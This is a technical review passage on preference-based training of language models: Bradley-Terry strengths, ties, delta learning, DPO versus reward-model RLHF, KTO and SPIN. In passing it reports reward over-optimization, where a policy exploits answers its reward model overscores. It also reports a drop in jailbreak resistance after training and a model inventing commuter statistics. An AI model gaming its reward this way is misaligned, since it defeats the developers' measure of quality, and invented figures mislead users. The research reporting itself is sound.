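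Most pairs get too few labels to measure the share of annotators who prefer one answer. Telling a 55% share apart from an even split takes about 400 judgements on a single pair. If only one annotator labels a pair, the observed share is 100%, and the formula gives an infinite margin. Stopping the training early keeps the margin finite, as do other pairs with similar answers but different labels. In practice, the model learns how strong a preference is from patterns across many pairs.

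A share also measures how reliably people choose an answer, which is different from how much they care. If two answers differ only by a spelling mistake, nearly everyone will choose the correctly spelled one but consider the difference trivial. The Bradley-Terry model treats this near-unanimity as a very strong preference.

Developers can also ask annotators how strongly they prefer an answer. Wang and colleagues used three levels, from "slightly better" (*m* = 1) to "much better" (*m* = 3), and tried two ways of adding *m* to the reward model's loss. One subtracts *m* from the difference between the two answers' scores, so the preferred answer has to outscore the other by more. The other multiplies the whole loss by *m*, which is like including a "much better" pair three times. The reward model's overall benchmark score was 91.5 with both the ordinary loss and subtraction, and 92.7 with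 multiplication. Multiplying the loss by *m* made little difference in DPO. The policy scored 52.9 on Arena Hard, a test in which another model judges answers to difficult prompts, compared with 52.8 for ordinary DPO.

In principle, a fixed reward can show how strongly one response is preferred to another, because a well-fitted reward model expresses this through the gap between its scores. Choices can show it too, as long as the judges' verdicts vary. If a program always returns the same verdict on a pair, each response is chosen either 0% or 100% of the time, and those shares don't show how strong the preference is.

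### Ties

Developers often discard pairs in which neither answer is clearly better. Chen and colleagues cite the developers of Llama 3, who dropped pairs with similar answers before DPO. Wang and colleagues removed the 22% of their samples in which annotators' preferences averaged to zero. But a tie contains information, because a share of 50% in the formula above gives a margin of zero, which means the policy should keep the two answers in the same proportion as the reference model does.

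The ordinary DPO loss has no way to use this, because it needs a winner. Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley-Terry model with an extension that Rao and Kupper published in 1967. It assumes that a judge cannot perceive differences below a threshold α and calls them ties. If *d* is the difference between the two scores,

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma(d-\alpha),\qquad P(y_2\succ y_1)=\sigma(-d-\alpha)$$

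and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Chen and colleagues set α to log 3, or 1.10, so that two equally good answers tie half the time. At the margin of 0.7 from the worked pair, the preferred answer wins with probability 40%, loses with 14% and ties with 46%, whereas Bradley-Terry gives 67% to 33%. For a pair with a tie label, the loss is lowest when *d* is zero, so training shrinks the margin whichever answer is ahead. Christiano and colleagues had achieved a similar effect in 2017 by counting a tie as half a win for each clip.

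Chen and colleagues tested the idea on translation and summarization. For translation, they had a model produce 32 versions of each sentence and scored them with an automatic metric. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two non-identical versions with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summarization, they first ran DPO on the whole dataset, then treated the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt as a tie. Ordinary DPO did worse when they added the tied pairs and marked the slightly better answer as the winner. With the new loss, a policy trained on both kinds of pairs did about as well as DPO on clear pairs alone and stayed closer to the reference model.

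Training on tied pairs also reduced overconfidence. On new translation pairs with nearly equal scores, the model trained only on clear pairs tended to favour one answer with near certainty. With β = 0.1, it recognized 33% of the ties, while the model trained with the new loss recognized 72%, but recognition of clear preferences fell from 87% to 75%.

Automatic scores supplied all these ties, so the benefit comes from comparison itself rather than from human judgment. The experiments did not test whether ties judged by people would work as well. A fixed reward can also represent a tie by giving two answers nearly the same score, but a developer who keeps only pairs with a clear winner discards that information before training.

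### Answers that no one has judged

A fixed reward can in principle capture fine distinctions, unwritten criteria, strengths of preference and ties, but not judgements made after its developer froze it. Once training leads the policy to write answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, its scores for them are extrapolations. A new judgement of such an answer adds information that neither the old comparisons nor the reward model contains.

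This is the main argument for collecting preferences repeatedly. Lambert argues for on-policy data because each model has its own patterns of writing, and he cites the 14 stages of data collection for Meta's Llama 2. But as with Anthropic's weekly retraining, other things can improve between rounds, so we can't tell from a better model how much the fresh answers contributed.

This advantage depends on fresh judgements of new kinds of answers, and humans are one source of them. Unlike the finer distinctions that choices capture, it doesn't require a comparison, because a new rating or a thumbs-down would reveal the same fault.

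### A direction without a stopping point

An experiment with section headings shows how far training on pairs can move a model beyond the answers in them. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) started with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer. They trained copies of it on answers with a known number of headings, either by fine-tuning on single answers or by DPO on pairs.

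| Training | Answers used | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning | Nine headings | 24.6 |
| Fine-tuning | Three headings | 4.4 |
| Fine-tuning | Two headings | 2.9 |
| DPO | Three headings preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO | Two headings preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO | Three headings preferred to three | 6.1 |

The model already wrote more headings than any answer in the pairs. Training it to imitate the three-heading answers lowered its average, but training it to prefer them to two-heading answers raised the average almost fourteenfold, until nearly every word became a heading. The reversed and equal pairs rule out the explanation that DPO increases headings whatever the labels, so the model learned to add headings from the contrast between the two answers rather than from either one alone.

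The same pairs did not show how many headings would be enough. A preference for three headings over two fits both a reader who always wants more and one who thinks three is ideal. Either way, the DPO loss falls as the margin grows, and only the tie to the reference model and the length of training limit how far the policy moves toward more headings. A reward that peaked at six headings would have specified a target. Comparisons can do this only if they include pairs from both sides of the target, such as six headings preferred to five and six preferred to seven. In this experiment, looking at one 81-heading answer would have revealed the problem.

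Geng and colleagues call the difference in quality between the two answers in a pair its delta. They hypothesize that the delta can improve a model even when the better answer is no better than what the model already writes. To test this on general ability, they removed from the UltraFeedback dataset all answers from models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. They then trained two Llama 3 models on the remaining answers and averaged the results of eight benchmarks.

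| Model | Before training | Fine-tuned on the preferred answers | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Imitating the weaker models' answers made the model worse, while learning to prefer them to still weaker ones helped slightly. In a stricter test, the 8-billion-parameter model learned to prefer its own answers to those of its 3-billion-parameter sibling, so it never saw an answer better than it could already write. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. When Geng and colleagues reversed the labels, it fell to 63.2 instead. These differences are small, but they are in the direction the hypothesis predicts.

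Geng and colleagues saw larger gains when they replaced a full training recipe. The developers of the open model Tülu 3 had used GPT-4o to choose among answers from much stronger models. Geng and colleagues kept Tülu 3's prompts and its 8-billion-parameter starting model but used no judge. For each of about 265,000 prompts, they labelled an answer from Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct as preferred and one from the 1.5-billion-parameter version as rejected, assuming without checking that the larger model's answer was better. The starting model averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks. DPO raised the average to 63.4 with these pairs and to 63.0 with Tülu 3's own. When GPT-4o relabelled the pairs, it agreed with the ordering by size 80.5% of the time, and training on its labels gave 62.9.

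Labels can therefore be wrong in many individual cases and still work, provided that the preferred answers are better on average. Geng and colleagues examined why with a simplified model, in which a student sorts points into two classes and two teachers supply the preferred and rejected labels. The student, the better teacher and the worse teacher each correspond to a direction in space, and their accuracy depends on how closely that direction aligns with the true one. Let α₀, α_c and α_r be the cosines of the three angles with the true direction. Training moves the student along the better teacher's direction minus the worse teacher's, and the first steps help if

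$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\,E>0$$

*E* measures how closely the difference between the two teachers' errors lines up with the student's errors. The first term is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, even if both are worse than the student. With many dimensions, the errors are usually almost unrelated, so *E* is close to zero. If the student has 80% accuracy and the teachers have 70% and 60%, at least nine in ten pairs of teachers improve the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

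The geometry also shows why the length of training matters. If the errors in that example are completely unrelated, the student peaks at about 80.2%, then falls to about 57%, below both teachers, if it keeps moving in the same direction indefinitely. This model is far simpler than a language model, and its loss lacks the weighting that makes DPO's steps smaller as the margin grows. But it has the same weakness as the heading pairs, since the contrast gives a useful direction without indicating how far to move.

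The contrast between the two answers also has to be large enough, and the answers must suit the model. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o score the answers from 1 to 5. The trained model improved as the average gap within pairs grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Training on two of the datasets left the model worse than it started. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred answers, and a model with 32 or 14 billion parameters wrote the rejected ones. The probability of both answers fell during training, which Razin and colleagues call likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues suspect that this does particular harm when both answers are much better than the trained model's own, because training then makes good behaviour less likely.

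No person labelled any of these pairs. The first set was ranked by number of headings, UltraFeedback by an AI judge, and the Qwen pairs by model size. The study is therefore strong evidence that relative judgements can be useful without people making them. It is weaker evidence on whether human judgement can be removed from the whole process, because the Qwen models had already been instruction-tuned, which may have used human preferences. The eleven benchmarks also mainly test knowledge, reasoning, code and instruction following, so they reveal little about taste.

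Ranking answers by the size of the model that wrote them can miss differences in safety. The starting model resisted 90.1% of attempts to trick it into unsafe answers. That fell to 74.7% after training on pairs from the 3-billion- and 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models, and to 79.1% after training on Tülu 3's data. The larger Qwen model was easier to trick than the smaller one, resisting 57.6% of attempts compared with 71.1%. Geng and colleagues think the pairs therefore pushed the model toward less safe answers. A judge who read the answers could have preferred the smaller model's answer whenever it was safer.

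## If the comparisons hold all the information, why does a reward model often help?

A developer who has collected comparisons can train a language model on them directly or fit a reward model to them first. The reward model can't add information about what people want, yet fitting one first often produces a better language model. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that makes this puzzle precise and reports experiments meant to explain it.

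The data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, implies that nothing computed from a dataset can contain more information about the people who produced it than the dataset does. A reward model is computed from human comparisons, so neither the model nor its scores for new answers can add information about the people who made those comparisons. The reward model does inherit general knowledge from the pretrained network it starts from, but so does the policy.

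### When both routes lead to the same policy

Let Π be the set of policies that a network can represent. Each policy gives every answer a score, namely its log-probability. Direct training chooses the policy whose scores best explain the comparisons:

$$\hat\pi_{\mathrm{direct}}=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\sum_{i}-\log\sigma\big(\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

This is DPO with β = 1 and no reference model. The longer route minimizes the same loss over a set of reward functions R, which gives a reward model r̂, and then looks for the policy

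$$\hat\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\hat r(x,y)]+H(\pi)$$

The entropy *H*, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability, replaces the KL penalty. By the theorem, the two policies are identical if R contains exactly the scores that policies in Π can give.

Both routes minimize the same loss over the same set of functions, so r̂ must equal log π̂_direct. By the reasoning behind DPO, the best policy for r̂ gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r̂. Since e^r̂ equals π̂_direct, reinforcement learning recovers the policy that direct training found.

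The theorem holds for any number of comparisons, whichever answers they cover. It assumes that both optimizations are exact and that each has a single best solution. Swamy and colleagues prove the same result for DPO with a reference model, provided that the network can represent the best of all possible policies. The assumption that the sets match is fairly realistic, because developers usually build a reward model from the same network as the policy and replace only its last layer.

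### The same data, two results

To test whether the routes also agree in practice, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using about 93,000 of the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. They trained one copy of the model on these pairs with ordinary DPO. For the second copy, they fitted a reward model to the same pairs, starting from the same fine-tuned model. The second copy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for DPO. This is a form of *online* DPO, in which the pairs come from the model in training instead of a fixed dataset.

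Both copies trained for the same number of steps with the same settings, and only the pairs differed. With GPT-4o as the judge on 600 posts, online DPO had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher. The gap stayed about the same when the researchers trained on smaller fractions of the comparisons. A round of online DPO also improved the model already trained with ordinary DPO, more than a second pass over the human pairs did.

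GPT-4o might be biased toward online DPO's outputs, so Swamy and colleagues also scored each policy, without a judge, on the mathematical objective that both routes are meant to optimize. Online DPO still did better. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) later reported a similar gap on Anthropic's dialogue data, where GPT-4 judged the answers of a PPO-trained model better than those of a DPO-trained one.

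### Explanations that cover only part of the gap

Answers from the current model might be better training material, but Swamy and colleagues don't think this fully explains why a reward model helps. The labels on those answers still come from a reward model fitted to the old data, and in principle, someone could compute the best policy for a given reward model without sampling any answers.

Extra data can also make a problem easier to solve without adding information, just as filling in more squares makes a Sudoku easier even if it already has only one solution. If this were why a reward model helps, adding more redundant pairs should help further. The researchers nearly tripled the number of pairs by adding prompts from the fine-tuning data, and the win rate barely changed.

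Another possibility is that reward models benefit more than policies do from varied data, such as the human comparisons, which included summaries by many models. To test this, the researchers built a narrower dataset of summaries written by the fine-tuned model, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. Online DPO still improved the model that had been through ordinary DPO. But when it started from the fine-tuned model, it only matched ordinary DPO, losing the advantage it had in the main experiment. Part of that advantage may therefore have come from the age and origin of the compared answers, although the labeller had also changed.

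The remaining candidate is coverage, which is how much of the range of possible answers the comparisons include. In 2024 work that Swamy and colleagues summarize, Song and colleagues proved that DPO needs broader coverage than RLHF because it can't otherwise keep the policy near the reference model. The toy example from the derivation shows why. The reference model gave A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If annotators have compared only A and B, and β = 1, the DPO loss determines only the ratio of B's probability to A's, which should be about 1.63. A policy that gives the three answers 18%, 29% and 53% has this ratio, and so does one that gives them 3.8%, 6.2% and 90%, so the two have the same DPO loss however bad C is.

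The KL penalty in RLHF averages over everything a policy might write, so it distinguishes the two policies. It is 0.32 for the first and 1.16 for the second. RLHF also has a reward score for C, though that score may be a poor guess. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* states more generally that DPO's set of solutions contains all of RLHF's and can contain others.

Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage contributes to the gap but doubt that it explains all of it. Adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO narrows the gap without closing it. SimPO has no reference model and still does well on several benchmarks. And in Swamy and colleagues' own experiments, both routes used the same form of regularization.

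### Over-optimization with and without a reward model

Reward models also have trouble with answers that were never compared. Over-optimization means raising a score past the point where it tracks quality. In RLHF, it happens when the policy finds answers that the reward model scores too highly. Leaving out the reward model doesn't remove the problem, since the implicit reward is also a score fitted to a limited set of pairs. For example, Pipano and colleagues' summarization model got worse with further passes of DPO.

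*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. DPO matches RLHF only under a condition that its derivation assumes without stating. When that condition fails, the best policy for the RLHF objective does not minimize the DPO loss, because widening the margin beyond the true difference in reward lowers the loss further. The two methods then lead to different policies, however carefully the developer trains.

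A fixed score that isn't a neural reward model can fail in the same way. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a model learned creative writing from a judge that graded its answers against a fixed written checklist. The training reward nearly reached its maximum, but the win rate against the starting model fluctuated and stopped improving after a few hundred steps. The paper suggests judging the model's answers against each other as a remedy, because the answers to beat improve along with the model.

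### Judging may be simpler to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging summaries well is simpler to learn than writing them well. Similarly, recognizing that a path through a maze reaches the exit without crossing a wall is much easier than writing down the right turn at every junction, which needs far more examples. On this account, fitting a network to a limited number of comparisons yields a fairly simple reward function. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are best for some simple reward, while direct training searches all policies.

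DPO also fits a kind of reward, so it may seem to enjoy the same advantage. But its reward is a sum over tokens, and each term has to reflect everything that could follow. For an answer that is still incomplete, the value the policy has to learn is

$$q(x,y_{\le t})=\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\,\text{completions}\,\sim\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\Big]$$

where the average is over the ways in which the reference model might finish it. Suppose an opening word leads to a poor answer with reward 0 in 90% of cases and to a good one with reward 2 in the other 10%. With β = 1, the value of that word is log(0.9 + 0.1 × 7.39), or 0.49. A reward model has to learn only that the finished answers are worth 0 and 2. The policy has to learn 0.49 as well, and this number depends on the habits of the reference model.

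Several results fit this explanation. When Swamy and colleagues tested the scores on held-out comparisons, ordinary reward models predicted people's choices best. Rewards computed from a policy's log-probabilities alone did worse, and DPO's implicit rewards, which also involve the reference model, did worst. The order was the same when they used each kind of score to pick the best of many new summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy worked about as well for picking summaries as one the policy's size, which suggests that judging summaries is a fairly simple task.

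If the explanation is right, the gap should also disappear when judging is no simpler than writing. The researchers tested this in two ways. They asked for summaries of only two words, and a round of online DPO improved the DPO-trained model by at most about one percentage point. They also scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written reference summary. To judge summaries by that measure, a model must have learned the reference text, in which case it can also write it. Online DPO brought no improvement here, but another pass of ordinary DPO brought a little, so the model had not reached its limit.

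These are good tests, but they changed more than the difficulty of judging. GPT-4o wrote, labelled and evaluated the two-word summaries, and such short texts may leave little room for one method to outperform another. All the experiments used one task and models of at most 6.9 billion parameters. Except for ROUGE-L, they also relied on either GPT-4o or a direct calculation of the objective. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others. They expect a wider gap on long conversations and tasks with many steps, but did not test that.

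*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) partly supports this. Two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, each chose the best of several of their own answers on tasks without a checkable solution. The chosen answers won more than half of their comparisons even when the model had only two to choose from, and they won more often as the number of options grew. Both models could therefore recognize answers better than the ones they typically wrote, and the larger model gained more from choosing.

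*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found a limit to this. When a 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained to judge its own answers, its judgement hardly improved, and using it as a judge did not improve the policy. A 32-billion-parameter model trained to judge the same small model's answers gained 10% in accuracy and did improve the policy. The size of the judge had made little difference for summaries, but here it determined whether the policy improved, so the ease of judging depends on the task and the model.

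### Why implicit rewards generalize differently

Lin and colleagues observed in 2024, as Swamy and colleagues report, that DPO's implicit reward ranks unfamiliar answers less accurately than a separate reward model does. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that this gap is not caused by the policy having to write answers as well as judge them.

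A policy's implicit reward can provably separate correct from incorrect answers by a margin δ even if the policy is at most e^(δ/β) times as likely as the reference model to write a correct answer. With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.7, that factor is about 1,100. If the reference model writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts, a policy whose implicit reward separates the answers perfectly may still write one only about once in a million.

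To test this, the researchers trained Pythia-1B on Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes that visit every point of a network exactly once. These routes are easy to check but hard to find. The policy's implicit reward ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, so the separate model had no advantage in ranking even on a task where checking is far easier than generating. But the policy never produced a valid route, which illustrates why DPO alone may not be enough. A policy can rank answers well and still generate bad ones, so a further step has to use its rankings to improve its answers.

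Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness to the implicit reward's dependence on the particular tokens in an answer. Training on a preferred answer can therefore lower the score of another answer that means the same. A separate reward model is less prone to this because it scores the network's internal representation of the whole answer, which mostly reflects meaning. The researchers trained both kinds of reward on responses that agreed or disagreed with a statement, always preferring agreement. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate reward model was still always right, while the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time. That is far worse than guessing, so training had pushed the paraphrases' scores in the wrong direction.

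That experiment used only eight handwritten responses, and the effect is milder on realistic data. The researchers trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. Separate reward models were usually more accurate than implicit rewards on new answers of the same kind and on paraphrased or translated ones. On mathematics and code, which the training data for this test did not focus on, implicit rewards did as well or better. A reward model is therefore better mainly at recognizing familiar qualities in new wording, which is much of what it has to do when a policy writes new answers to familiar kinds of prompts.

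### When the reward model is the weaker part

Swamy and colleagues' theorem assumes that the reward model and the policy can express the same preferences. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows what happens with unlimited data when one or both cannot fully express those preferences.

| What the networks can represent | Which method gives the better policy |
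|---|---|
| The true reward and the best policy | Neither: they are equal |
| Only the true reward | RLHF, in some cases even against online DPO |
| Only the best policy | DPO, in some cases |
| Neither, with matching limits | RLHF and ordinary DPO are equal, but online DPO can beat both |
| Neither, with different limits | Either can win |

Their experiments with the 774-million-parameter GPT-2-large agree with the table. RLHF beat online DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers and used the true scoring model as the reward. Online DPO won when they trained all of the policy's layers but only the last part of the reward model. Shi and colleagues think a weak reward model also explains why DPO outperformed PPO in Rafailov and colleagues' original experiments, where the reward model started from GPT-2-large and was trained only briefly. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed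 it after the fact and did not repeat those experiments with a better reward model.

With limited data, a reward model can have an advantage even if both networks could represent the true reward. Suppose an answer has *d* measurable features, of which only *k* affect people's preferences. Shi and colleagues built a simple two-token task in which the reward model's error shrinks in proportion to *k* log *d*/*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons, while the error of DPO's implicit reward shrinks only in proportion to *d*/*n*. With 1,000 features of which 50 matter, *k* log *d* is about 345, so the reward model would need roughly a third as many comparisons, ignoring constant factors. DPO can't take advantage of the fact that few features matter, because the values it has to learn for incomplete answers depend on the reference model's probabilities as well as the true reward.

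The factor of three depends on searching for the few relevant features, which is often too slow to be practical. The guarantee for a faster method is too weak to prove the same advantage. Still, when the researchers trained GPT-2-large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons of answers for quality or safety, the separate reward model learned more from the same data, most clearly when data was scarce.

### What happens to the demand for new labels

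Swamy and colleagues' summarization model generated about 2.3 million summaries for online DPO, and no person read any of them. Instead, a reward model trained on about 93,000 earlier human judgements scored them. With 25 summaries per post, it could have ordered nearly 28 million pairs.

A developer without a reward model has to get labels for new answers from people, an AI judge, or the policy's own implicit reward. The implicit reward needs no extra training, and Swamy and colleagues found that it could pick out better summaries from those a DPO-trained model wrote, though a separate reward model ranked them considerably better. Skipping the reward model therefore removes a training stage but can increase the need for new comparisons. In Shi and colleagues' analysis, for instance, online DPO gets every new label from the true preferences, which in practice would mean asking people repeatedly.

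Many developers combine the approaches by using a reward model to label answers for direct training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example called RRHF, which uses a reward model to rank answers, then trains the policy to give higher-ranked answers higher probabilities, without reinforcement learning.

A reward model's labels become less reliable as the policy changes. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* isolates this effect better than Anthropic's weekly retraining did. It compares three judges trained from the same 32-billion-parameter model with the same recipe. They differed only in which model wrote the answers they learned from. The judge that learned from the policy's own answers did better than those that learned from a weaker or stronger model's answers. This is good evidence that judges should see answers from the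 model being trained, at least in mathematics.

The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that online preference training can reveal ranking errors that don't show up in a fixed dataset, but only among the fresh answers the model produces. If the model never writes a good answer to some kind of request, labellers can't prefer one.

Repeated human labelling is also slow and expensive. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a fairly small contract of about $500,000, with a vendor delivering comparisons in weekly batches over six weeks. The developer expects to discard more of the early batches, while the annotators and instructions settle, and hopes the data will visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth week. An inexperienced team may see no improvement by then. It still has to accept the remaining batches, and may end up paying people to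 compare answers from a model it doesn't trust.

### Choosing which answers to compare

If human labels are that expensive, it matters which pairs people see. The simplest method is to draw both answers from the current policy. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) lists several alternatives. A developer can pair the best and worst of many samples, pair an answer from the current policy with one from a reference model, or train several reward models and use their disagreement to help choose the answers.

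PILAF (Policy-Interpolated Learning for Aligned Feedback) corrects a mismatch between the DPO loss and the goal of training. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people choose the better answer 95% of the time when the reward difference is 3, and 99% of the time when it is 5. These rates are almost the same, so the loss barely distinguishes the two cases, but the larger difference matters much more for maximizing reward. Training therefore gives too little weight to pairs with large differences when both answers are drawn from the policy.

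Feng and colleagues compensate by drawing such pairs more often. They define two variants of the current policy, using its implicit reward r̂:

$$\pi^{+}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)},\qquad \pi^{-}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,e^{-\hat r(x,y)}$$

The variant π⁺ goes further in the direction training has already moved the policy, and π⁻ goes back towards the reference model. For the optimal policy in the toy example with β = 1, π⁺ gives A, B and C probabilities of 4%, 16% and 80%, while π⁻ is exactly the reference model. The method draws one answer from each variant for about 64% of pairs, and both answers from the current policy for the rest. In general, if a pair with an implicit margin of 3 and a pair with a margin of zero are equally likely under ordinary sampling, this method draws the first about 5.5 times as often as the second. Feng and colleagues prove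 that a DPO step on pairs drawn this way points in nearly the same direction as a step that increases the true reward minus the KL penalty.

They tested a simplified version of the scheme on Llama-3.1-8B, with new pairs either after every pass through the data or at every training step. In both settings, it reached a higher reward than the other sampling methods while staying closer to the reference model. With new pairs after every pass, it cut the cost of labels and computation by more than 40%. Saving 40% on the labels in Lambert's $500,000 contract would save about $200,000.

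Shi and colleagues found two limits to the method. If the policy network can't represent the best policy, online DPO can remain worse than RLHF even with PILAF's pairs. The approximation behind PILAF also gets worse when rewards differ widely or when the implicit reward is far from the true one, which is likely early in training, when a developer has the fewest labels.

The saving also may not carry over to human annotators. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, a reward model, Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B, was used both in place of annotators and to measure the final results. It scores every answer on a single consistent scale, whereas people's preferences can be circular.

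## Can feedback that is not pairwise steer a model as well?

The methods described so far all learn from pairs, whether or not a human picks the winner. But people also give feedback without comparing answers, by clicking a thumbs-down, writing an ideal answer or stating a rule. If training on such feedback works equally well, models don't need relative judgements, and the first of the three claims is false.

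### A label for each answer

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) needs only a prompt, an answer and a label of desirable or undesirable for that answer. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (*KTO*, 2024) based it on prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value uncertain outcomes. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and losses weigh more than gains of the same size.

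KTO applies this to the log-ratio from DPO, *r* = log(π_θ/π_ref). The value of an answer is

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r-z_0)\big) & \text{if the answer is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r)\big) & \text{if it is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

and the loss is the average of λ − *v*, where λ is the weight for that kind of label. The reference point *z*₀ is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model, which equals the average log-ratio of the policy's own answers. A desirable answer therefore counts as a gain only if its probability has risen by more than is typical of what the policy writes. Calculating *z*₀ exactly would require many new samples. Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by matching each prompt in a batch with the answer to a different prompt, averaging the log-ratios and replacing a negative average with zero.

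The pair from the DPO example shows how the two losses differ. The table uses β = 0.1, weights of 1, and an assumed *z*₀ of 0 at the start and 1 afterwards.

| State of the policy | KTO loss, desirable answer | KTO loss, undesirable answer | DPO loss for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| Desirable up by 2, undesirable down by 5 | 0.475 | 0.354 | 0.403 |
| Desirable down by 1, undesirable down by 8 | 0.550 | 0.289 | 0.403 |

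DPO does not distinguish the last two states. Under KTO, the loss on the desirable answer rises when that answer becomes less likely, which counteracts likelihood displacement. Displacement can still happen, because the two KTO losses in the last row add up to less than they did at the start. Ethayarajh and colleagues also report that too high a learning rate lowers the implicit rewards of both desirable and undesirable answers.

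"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" tested KTO on seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, using public preference datasets in which every pair was split into one desirable and one undesirable answer. GPT-4 judged the results. After supervised fine-tuning, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without that stage, KTO did better than DPO on the three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters. Another model, trained on UltraFeedback, solved 53.5% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K with KTO and 40.0% with DPO.

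Seeing both answers from a pair might still have helped the model, so the researchers also trained that model on only one answer from each pair. It solved 50.0% of the problems with half the data. In another test, they removed 90% of the desirable answers, which left most undesirable answers without a partner, and gave the remaining desirable answers more weight to compensate. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way still did better than the same model trained with DPO on the full set.

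These results show that a loss function can work without pairs. They are weaker evidence that labels can be collected without comparisons, because in these datasets "desirable" meant that someone or something had preferred the answer to another one. An annotator who sees a single answer has to decide how good it must be to count as desirable. Ethayarajh and colleagues call their conversion of pairs into labels naive and expect a more careful one to work better.

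KTO's loss also includes a kind of comparison. DPO compares the preferred answer with the rejected one, while KTO compares each answer with the policy's typical behaviour, represented by the term *z*₀. Removing *z*₀ lowered the score by 4.0 points on GSM8K and by 3.6 on a set of harder reasoning tasks.

DPO gives most weight to the pairs that the policy ranks most wrongly, whereas KTO's gradient shrinks towards zero for answers far from the reference point on either side. KTO training therefore largely ignores an answer labelled good that the policy scores very low. This helps if the label is wrong, but hurts if the label is right and the example is merely hard. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore recommend DPO when the preferences are clean and consistent, and KTO when they are noisy or when the feedback is already binary. Developers still use KTO for narrower purposes. *MR-Align* (2025),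 for example, builds on it to make reasoning models more factual.

### Demonstrations as winners

A demonstration is a single written answer, with no worse answer to compare it to. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) creates the comparison by assuming that the model's own answers are worse. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) start with a model already fine-tuned on demonstrations. The model answers the same prompts, and each demonstration becomes the winner over the model's own answer *y′*. They train the model on these pairs with the DPO loss, using its previous version as the reference model. After each round, the newly trained model writes the next set of losing answers. Chen and colleagues prove that the process stops changing the model only when its answers have the same distribution as the demonstrations.

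One example in the SPIN paper is a question about how commuters travel in Southampton. The demonstration named buses as the traditional favourite, with a caveat about having no current data. The fine-tuned model answered that 55% of commuters drove and gave precise figures for other kinds of transport. After a round of SPIN, it answered without percentages. Nobody had marked the invented figures as a fault, but they appeared in the model's answer and not in the demonstration.

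Across six benchmarks, SPIN raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points, the second added 1.32, and later rounds added less. After one round, SPIN's average was comparable to that of a DPO model trained from the same starting point on about 62,000 extra pairs judged by GPT-4. After two rounds, it was higher. Two more passes of ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations improved results by no more than 1%.

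A theorem by Swamy and colleagues makes that advantage puzzling. They consider a version of SPIN that drops the logistic function σ from the loss and always draws the losing answers from the current policy. On average, its training steps are exactly those of supervised fine-tuning. The part of the step that pushes down the model's own answers vanishes, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\big]=\sum_{y'}\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}=\nabla\sum_{y'}\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)=\nabla 1=0$$

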